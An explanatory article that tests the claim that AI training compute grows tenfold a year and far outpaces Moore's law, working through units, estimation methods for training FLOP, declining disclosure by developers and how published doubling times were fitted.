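# The growth of AI computing power and the claim that it outpaces other technologies

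## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system means adjusting millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a system, has risen steeply since about 2010. Researchers follow it closely because they can count it. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by the AI company OpenAI, describes compute as one of three drivers of progress, along with better algorithms and data, and as by far the easiest of the three to measure. People also often cite the growth of training compute as evidence that AI is moving faster than other technologies.

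Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) made one version of the argument in *The AI power paradox*, published in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that August. Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman had co-founded the laboratory DeepMind and was then running a start-up, Inflection AI. They called AI "hyper-evolutionary" and wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had risen tenfold every year for ten years. They also wrote that the leading models of 2023 used five billion times the computing power of those of a decade earlier, and that Moore's law, the long-standing benchmark for progress in computing, looked "quaint" by comparison.

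Bremmer and Suleyman were making a political argument, that the speed of AI makes it harder to govern as time passes, which is the paradox of the title. European rules for internet platforms had taken a decade or more, and the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would apply in full only from 2026, by which time they expected models to have changed beyond recognition. They proposed new international bodies, including a scientific panel like the one on climate change and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to react to crises. In his own summary for GZERO Media, his news company, Bremmer put the growth figures first among the reasons AI is hard to govern. The argument depends on AI itself changing quickly, and more compute is evidence of that only if it brings new abilities. Bremmer and Suleyman asserted that it does, writing that unexpected capabilities emerge with each tenfold increase.

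Four months later, in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) dropped the intermediate step. They wrote that AI's "rate of improvement" would far surpass Moore's law, and cited the tenfold yearly rise in computation as the evidence. But a developer can increase the compute behind a model tenfold by renting ten times as many chips, with no advance in chips or AI methods, and the increase doesn't measure how much better the model gets.

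*The Coming Wave*, the book Suleyman published with Bhaskar in the same season, uses "hyper-evolution" more broadly. It lists hyper-evolution, asymmetric impact, breadth of use and autonomy as four features that make new technologies hard to contain, and defines hyper-evolution as "a fast, iterative platform for creation". The definition gives no rate of growth. It covers synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as much as AI, and Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) read it the same way in their review of the book for *Joint Force Quarterly*. So in the book AI shares hyper-evolution with other new technologies, whereas the *Foreign Affairs* essay treats it as part of what makes AI different and uses the compute figures to demonstrate it.

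### Units, growth rates and Moore's law

The unit in all these claims is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Amounts of computing are measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or machine is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Popular texts often use "flops" for both. According to *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second without rest, they would need about 22 days to match what a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, does in one second. That works out at about 15 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). Multiplying speed by time gives an amount of computing. The petaflop/s-day, a unit OpenAI used in 2018, is the amount a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

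Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. A frontier model is one of the few with the most training compute at the time of its release. The number of models that count as frontier is a convention that varies between studies.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If it goes from A to B in t years, that yearly growth factor is

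g = (B / A)^(1/t)

and the doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Fourfold growth a year is a doubling every six months. A doubling every 24 months is a yearly factor of 1.41.

For exponential growth, "six times as fast" has a fixed meaning only when it compares logarithmic growth rates, ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor. For tenfold growth a year, ln g is 2.30, and for 1.41-fold growth it is 0.347, so the first is 6.6 times as fast as the second. This ratio is the same over any period, and it is also the ratio of the doubling times, 24 months to 3.6 months. Other comparisons can mislead because their ratios change with the period. The growth factors have a ratio of about 7 over one year, 50 over two years (100 to 2), and some 300 million over ten years (ten billion to 32). The percentage increases over one year, 900% and 41%, have a ratio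 of about 22, which also changes over longer periods.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up a processor, doubles about every two years. Bremmer and Suleyman described it in 2023 as a doubling of "computing power", which refers to performance. Both have since used narrower wording. Suleyman wrote of transistor density, and Bremmer (2025), in *AI will reshape politics globally*, wrote of the number of transistors doubling every 18 to 24 months. A quantity that grows tenfold a year doubles 6.6 times as fast as one with a 24-month doubling time, but only 5.0 times as fast as one with an 18-month doubling time. Bremmer also announced a successor, "Nadella's Law", after a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI performance had gone from doubling every 18 months to about every six. Nadella attached no unit to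 "performance", so his version is harder to check than the one from 2023.

However it is worded, Moore's law describes a single chip, while training compute is the total for a whole project, which can use as many chips as its owner can pay for and connect.

### The arithmetic of the 2023 claim

Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Over ten years, compute would grow ten-billion-fold, twice the five billion that Bremmer and Suleyman gave in their next sentence. Five-billion-fold growth in ten years works out to 9.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.7 months, so the discrepancy is small and probably comes from rounding. Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote that the compute behind the best models had grown from two petaFLOP to ten billion petaFLOP (2 × 10¹⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP) in "less than ten years". This is exactly a five-billion-fold increase, which would take 9.7 years at tenfold a year.

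The starting value matters far more. Two petaFLOP is close to the 2.3 that OpenAI had estimated for DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, so DQN is the likely base of the calculation. DQN was a celebrated result, but its network was small and its training compute was well behind the frontier. OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, is 470 petaFLOP, about 200 times as much. From AlexNet to the same 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, training compute grew about 21 million-fold, or 4.6-fold a year, which is about half the yearly factor calculated from DQN.

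In 2018, OpenAI had already reported growth of "roughly a factor of 10 each year" between AlexNet and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. When the book came out in 2023, Suleyman told Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which is also tenfold a year.

### The 2026 restatement

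By April 2026 Suleyman was chief executive of Microsoft AI, and he restated the claim over a longer period and at a lower rate. Suleyman (2026), in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, put the growth since 2010 at a trillion-fold, from roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP for early systems to over 10²⁶ for the largest current models. (He wrote "training data" there, but FLOP measure computing, and the longer version on his own website has "training compute".)

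A trillion-fold increase over the 16 years to 2026 works out to 5.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 4.8 months. The website version assigns the upper figure to the largest models of 2025, which shortens the period to 15 years and raises the rate to 6.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 4.5 months. Since "over 10²⁶" is a lower bound, the true rates could be somewhat higher. Suleyman gave a separate figure of fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

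Compute that grows 5.6-fold a year doubles 5.0 times as fast as under a 24-month Moore's law, compared with 6.6 times as fast for the tenfold growth claimed in 2023. The difference compounds. Over ten years, 5.6-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 32 million, while tenfold growth multiplies it by ten billion. Had the tenfold pace continued from 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2023, the largest models would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of the 2026 essay.

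Suleyman also forecast a further 1,000-fold rise in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. Fivefold growth a year would produce only about 80-fold by then. Better methods could account for most of the rest. Suleyman cites a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, which combined with the fivefold growth gives 14-fold a year, enough for somewhat more than 1,000-fold by the end of 2028. On this reading, effective compute is the number of operations that older methods would have needed for the same result, so it combines the amount of computing with improvement in the technology. But in the longer version, Suleyman defines the term as the number of calculations a computer actually runs during training, which would exclude gains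 from better algorithms.

### Four quantities called "AI computing power"

The other figures in the 2026 essay describe four different quantities. The first is the size of the largest training run, meaning the compute used to train the biggest single model. The second is the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in existence. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. An H100 reaches 989 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) and the newer B200 reaches 2,250, so one B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The third quantity is the speed of one chip. The fourth is computing per dollar, or price-performance, which is the speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The yearly factors and doubling times below are calculated from Suleyman's numbers.

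| Quantity | Unit | Figure given in 2026 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | FLOP | fivefold a year since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Installed base | H100-equivalents | tenfold in three years, to 100 million by 2027 (forecast) | 2.2 | 11 months |
| Speed of one chip | FLOP/s | 312 to 2,250 teraFLOP/s in six years | 1.4 | 25 months |
| Computing per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar | Microsoft's Maia 200 chip 30% better than the rest of its fleet | none given | none given |

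The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and the duration of the run. It can therefore grow much faster than chips improve. AlexNet trained on two graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs, and the largest clusters of 2026 hold over 100,000. The number of chips alone has therefore grown 50,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI concluded in 2018 that researchers' ability to use more chips at once and willingness to pay for them had contributed more to the growth than custom hardware had. It measured compute per model, rather than the speed of a GPU or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

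The installed base grows as factories ship chips and shrinks as owners retire them. It can grow even if training runs stay the same size, because the same chips are also used to answer users' requests (inference). OpenAI reported that inference already accounted for most neural-network computing in 2018. A training run of fixed duration can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only by using a larger share of it, so it cannot do so indefinitely. At the rates in the table, that share would rise from 1% to 100% in five and a half years.

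The growth rate of chip speed also depends on dates and definitions, although chip speed looks like the simplest of the four. Suleyman's magazine essay spreads the rise from 312 to 2,250 teraFLOP/s over six years, a doubling every 25 months, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. His website version dates the faster chip, the B200, to 2024, which shortens the period to four years and the doubling time to 17 months. The B200 also joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so some of its advantage comes from having more silicon. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers. Developers have moved from 32-bit formats towards 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, and a comparison across formats includes the speed gained from that change.

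Computing per dollar links the other three measures to their cost. Doubling both a chip's speed and its price leaves computing per dollar unchanged. If the computing used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year while computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold, developers must spend about 3.6 times as much on the largest run each year as they did the year before. The figure for the Maia 200 compares products at a single date, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

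A benchmark that Suleyman cites shows two of these effects separately. In 2020, training the language model BERT took 167 minutes on eight of Nvidia's V100 chips. In 2023 it took 5.5 minutes on eight H100s, 30 times as fast with the same number of chips. On 256 H100s it took under 20 seconds, a further gain of 16.5 times. Suleyman compared both gains with the roughly threefold improvement that Moore's law would predict over three years. But the second gain required 32 times as many chips, and each did useful work at only about half the rate of a chip in the eight-H100 run because the chips spent much of their time communicating with one another.

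## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Few developers state how much compute they used to train a model, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. For its 2018 analysis, OpenAI counted the operations in the training run or, where a paper gave too little detail, multiplied the speed of the chips by the time they ran. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the institute's database of AI models, describes both methods and a third, which estimates compute from benchmark scores (results on standard tests) when developers disclose almost nothing about a model.

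### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. For each token, training involves a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the prediction improves. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the program has to calculate, for every layer of the model, how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

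training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens that the model sees twice count twice.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. Nvidia has published a fuller count for this model that includes attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. The count is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the simple formula gives. At that rate, the whole run would take 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention takes more computation per token in longer sequences, so by Nvidia's formula a token in a sequence of 131,072 takes about twice as many operations as one in a sequence of 8,192. But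 Meta trained on long sequences only near the end of the run, for about 800 billion tokens.

The formula fits language models better than it fits some other networks. Image-recognition networks such as AlexNet apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so Epoch AI counts their connections instead of their parameters. Researchers also differ in what they call an operation. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

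A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for a single token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the active parameters to estimate the compute for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and more than the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

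### Chips and running time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model, only the four factors that set the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed reached in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and memory has improved more slowly than chips' arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs. It prefers to count operations where it can, because that doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

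For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. The peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, and the Llama paper gives a utilisation of 38–43% depending on the stage of training. Taking 41%:

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 19% more than the operation count. Stoppages could explain much of the difference. Hardware faults and maintenance interrupted the run at least once a day, and Meta said a little over 90% of the total time went to useful training. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, the estimate falls to about 4.1 × 10²⁵, which matches Nvidia's fuller count.

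Without Meta's utilisation figure, the estimate would be much less precise. Assuming the typical 30–50% gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia reached about 54% when it ran the same model as a benchmark on up to 2,304 H100s, and using that figure would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, or 57% more than the operation count. The running time can also be misread. The Llama paper analyses failures during a 54-day period of training, and treating that period as the whole run would make the estimate about 30% too low.

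OpenAI found similar agreement between the two methods in 2018. For AlexNet, counting operations gave 470 petaFLOP, and the hardware method gave 500, assuming 33% utilisation. The widest gap among its published examples was nearly 50%, for a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a better design. So the methods agree well within a factor of two when developers publish the inputs, and the serious errors come from inputs that outsiders have to guess.

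### Number formats

One of those inputs is the format in which the chip stores numbers. The H100's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, and newer chips that support 4-bit numbers are faster still in that format. The practical gain is smaller than the increase in peak speed. In Nvidia's tests of Llama 3.1 405B on 2,304 chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lowered utilisation from 54% to 43% and cut the time needed to train on a trillion tokens from 24.8 days to 15.7, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

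In the hardware method, guessing the wrong number format gives the wrong peak speed. MedBERT, a small medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. According to Epoch AI, these gaps alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The number format also affects what a FLOP total means, because Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about 1.6 times as many FLOP with the same chips in the same time. If it uses the extra operations to train a larger model, its measured training compute grows just as if it had bought more chips. Comparisons with the 32-bit operations of the early 2010s have the same problem, although the lost precision matters little if a model learns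 as well from lower-precision operations.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither a language model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates. Newer models tend to get more performance from the same compute, so Epoch AI limits the reference group to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

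To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the reference group and estimated their compute as if it were secret. The results for the four models it removed one at a time are as follows.

| Model removed | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
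| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative". It applies the method mainly to closed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but only one of the models listed in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, had used more than that, so the test was in one respect easier than the real task.

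More seriously, the method attributes all good performance to compute. If a developer finds a better way to train, its model scores higher and the estimate goes up even though the compute hasn't. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the figure Suleyman quoted, a model released a year after the reference group would appear to have used 2.8 times its actual compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excludes reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer. By mid-2025 these already included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the estimates assume a link between compute and performance, they can't serve as evidence for one, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of any study of that link.

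### The decline in disclosure

Outsiders had much less need to guess a few years ago. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could list the parameters, tokens and training FLOP of OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Anyone can check these entries with the formula. For GPT-3, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the paper lists 3.14 × 10²³.

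According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. The two more accurate estimation methods need these inputs. The Index says outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, but it cautions that it can't fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models, because American developers haven't reported their compute directly.

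*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least. New criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

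Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. Nine have a "high-precision" compute estimate, 14 a "low-precision" one and ten a "speculative" one. All 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in the low-precision or speculative groups. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, only an argument that the model must have passed the threshold, usually because it outperformed an earlier model and its developer owned enough chips.

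Some of the low-precision numbers rest on little evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comments from Anthropic suggested a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. But the figure for GPT-4 is itself an estimate, and 40% of it was less than the compute Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch AI used the previous model's figure for Inflection-2.5.

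On its methods page, Epoch AI gives each confidence label a 90% interval: a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. However, the list of large models puts GPT-4 in the low-precision group.

### What the figure leaves out

Even an exact figure for training compute covers only the run that produced the model. Before that run, developers train smaller models to test ideas, generate synthetic data (training text written by other models), and train some models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had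 published accounts before listing their shares, it estimates 22.6% and 12.3% of much smaller budgets. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% without the company's video models. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

These omissions distort growth rates only if the share of a developer's research computing that goes to final runs changes. If that share were always a tenth, final runs and total research computing would grow at the same rate. Denain and Wu have data on one period for each of three companies, which is too little to tell whether the share is rising or falling.

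Smaller models are often trained with the help of larger ones, and the formula doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. For example, Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its 8-billion-parameter model in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining on general text. The formula gives an estimate of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model, which excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the 405B model.

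Post-training also makes it harder to separate training a model from running it. Generating text takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For part of Llama's post-training, Meta had a model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best one as training material. If the answers are of similar length, generating them takes 20 to 60 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 for training on it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to the results, makes such generation a routine part of training. Estimates based only on pretraining tokens omit this compute, and anyone who includes it must decide whether to count discarded attempts.

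Estimates differ in how they count training done after pretraining. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) separately from the main total, while Denain and Wu include all post-training in the final run. The hardware method is also less reliable for post-training, because chips run further below their peak speed when generating text. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix, so the same number of GPU-hours could represent very different amounts of computing.

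### How an error carries into a growth rate

If the estimate at the end of a growth calculation over t years is wrong by a factor of k, the yearly growth factor will be wrong by a factor of k^(1/t), so the error matters less over longer periods. The table assumes that compute actually grows fourfold a year and that the estimate for the starting model is exact.

| Estimate for the latest model | Apparent growth over two years | Apparent growth over ten years |
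|---|---|---|
| Too low by a factor of 3 | 2.3-fold a year (doubling in 9.9 months) | 3.6-fold a year (6.5 months) |
| Too low by a factor of 2 | 2.8-fold a year (8.0 months) | 3.7-fold a year (6.3 months) |
| Correct | 4.0-fold a year (6.0 months) | 4.0-fold a year (6.0 months) |
| Too high by a factor of 2 | 5.7-fold a year (4.8 months) | 4.3-fold a year (5.7 months) |
| Too high by a factor of 3 | 6.9-fold a year (4.3 months) | 4.5-fold a year (5.6 months) |

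Every rate in the table is far above the 1.41-fold a year of a Moore's law with a 24-month doubling time, so errors of this size can't explain why training compute appears to have grown faster than that. Over two years, though, they can make steady growth look like a sharp slowdown or acceleration. If compute grew fourfold a year for two years, an error by a factor of 31, the limit of Epoch AI's speculative band, could make the estimated rate anything from 0.7-fold a year, which is a decline, to 22-fold a year.

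Researchers usually fit a trend to many models, so random errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction do not. Benchmark-based estimates may overstate the compute of newer models by attributing gains from better methods to compute. If they do, and if such estimates become more common as developers disclose less, the fitted trend will overstate the growth in compute.

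## How doubling times are calculated and why published figures differ

The quickest way to get a growth rate from compute estimates is to calculate the yearly factor between an old model and a new one, but the result depends entirely on those two models. Most researchers instead fit a trend to many models. Their published doubling times since 2012 still range from three months to more than two years, mostly because they choose different models and dates.

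### Fitting a line to the logarithms

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Log-linear regression finds the line that best fits the data:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and a and b are the numbers to find. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Taking logarithms first makes a model at ten times the trend count as much as one at a tenth of it. Without that step, the few largest models would determine the result.

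The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time in months is

12 × log₁₀ 2 / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.7 therefore means fivefold growth a year and a doubling every 5.2 months. When growth is slow, rounding the slope can make the doubling time very imprecise. A slope rounded to 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the doubling time anywhere between 14 and 24 months.

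A model near the start or end of the period affects the fitted slope much more than one near the middle. Suppose a study includes one model a year for six years, with compute growing exactly fivefold each year. If the last model instead used 20 times as much compute as the trend predicts, the fitted growth would rise to 7.7-fold a year and the doubling time would fall from 5.2 months to 4.1. If the first model were 20 times above the trend instead, the fitted growth would be 3.3-fold a year and the doubling time 7.0 months. The same exceptionally large model can therefore make growth look too fast in a study that ends with it and too slow in one that begins with it.

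Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a slope is. They draw a new sample at random from their own list of models, allowing repeats, fit the line again, and repeat this about a thousand times. They then publish the range that contains 90% or 95% of the results. This interval accounts for chance in which models are on the list, but not for the effect of the rule used to select them.

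### OpenAI's 3.4 months

The tenfold figure goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted 15 systems released between 2012 and 2017. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the line of best fit had a doubling time of 3.4 months, for which they gave no uncertainty interval.

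Counting doublings confirms the figure. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. AlexNet (September 2012) and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) were 61 months apart, so there was one doubling every 3.4 months. That is 12-fold growth a year, which OpenAI rounded down to "roughly a factor of 10".

OpenAI changed its comparison with Moore's law after publishing its post. The research group AI Impacts copied the original wording a day after the post appeared, in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI's later version gives 3.4 months and two years. Training compute was doubling 5.1 times as fast as Moore's law according to the original figures and 7.1 times as fast according to the later ones, almost entirely because OpenAI used a longer doubling time for Moore's law.

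OpenAI's published figures are enough to work out the compute of 12 of the 15 systems. A line fitted to those 12 gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the official result, but this estimate is sensitive to single systems. AlphaGo Zero, at the very end of the period, used about 20 times as much compute as the next largest of the 12, Google's 2016 translation system. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero raises the doubling time to 3.6 months. Leaving out only DQN, a small Atari-playing network, does the same, because it lies far below the line near the start. Leaving out both raises the doubling time to 4.1 months, or 7.4-fold growth a year.

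AlphaGo Zero made OpenAI's estimate of growth somewhat too high, but growth from 2012 to 2017 was rapid even without it. Treating a five-year result as a lasting rate was a more serious error. OpenAI wrote that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would continue.

In an addendum in November 2019, OpenAI extended the data back to the perceptron, an early neural network, which it dated to 1959. From then until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The older estimates are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, but an error of that size has little effect on a doubling time calculated over so long a period. If one end of a 53-year series with a two-year doubling time were wrong by a factor of ten, the calculated doubling time would still be between 21 and 27 months. OpenAI also found that the booms and "winters" in AI funding had little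 visible effect on the trend, with compute rising through both.

### The apparent stall

By 2021 the largest training runs were far below OpenAI's trend line. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to the chart and found less than one doubling in the three years from 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it, and that staying on it would have required a run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. That figure may be too low, since a 3.4-month doubling time from AlexNet to April 2021, when Lyzhov's post appeared, would have required about 2,000 times GPT-3's compute.

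A 1.5-fold increase in the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 implies a doubling time of 53 months. If AlphaGo Zero used exactly 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, GPT-3 used 2.2 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time is 27 months. Both are slower than Moore's law, but both start from AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptional. From Google's translation system in September 2016 to GPT-3 in May 2020, compute grew about 45-fold, doubling every eight months. AlphaGo Zero distorts the estimates that start from it far more than it distorted OpenAI's, because it is one of only two data points in them and was one of 15 in OpenAI's.

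The finding also depended on the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days and arrived at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. Lyzhov used figures from DeepMind's later paper, 12 agents for 44 days, and got 2.0 × 10²³. A reader commenting on Lyzhov's post then pointed out that he had confused Google's chips with the boards that carry several of them, and corrected the total to 6 × 10²². The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest.

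### Three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset, of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, which made it possible to separate the general trend from the biggest projects. Each system had to advance its field and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. The researchers used their judgement to select systems from 2020 onward, which had had little time to collect citations. They dropped a few systems with unusually little compute and fitted separate lines to the rest. In each round of the bootstrap, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

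| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, without the largest systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The change around 2010 is the most reliable of these results. Growth became three to four times as fast, the intervals before and after are far apart, and moving the start of the deep-learning era to 2012 makes almost no difference. The doubling time before 2010 is less certain. The paper gives it as 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the results and 18 in the conclusion. A slope rounded to 0.2 would give 18 months, which may explain the last figure.

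The large-scale era is more debatable. According to Sevilla and colleagues, large companies began in late 2015 to train systems such as AlphaGo with 10 to 100 times the compute expected from the existing trend. Compute for these systems then grew more slowly than the earlier trend, which ordinary systems continued to follow. The researchers picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Stricter and looser thresholds gave doubling times between 10.3 and 11.6 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. But the researchers had few large-scale systems to study and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

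They also fitted their data over the period OpenAI had studied, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. So OpenAI's result was correct for its period, within the uncertainty. From December 2017 to February 2022, they got 4.5 months. Yet a single line fitted to the whole period from 2012 to 2022 gave 5.7 months, which is slower than either part.

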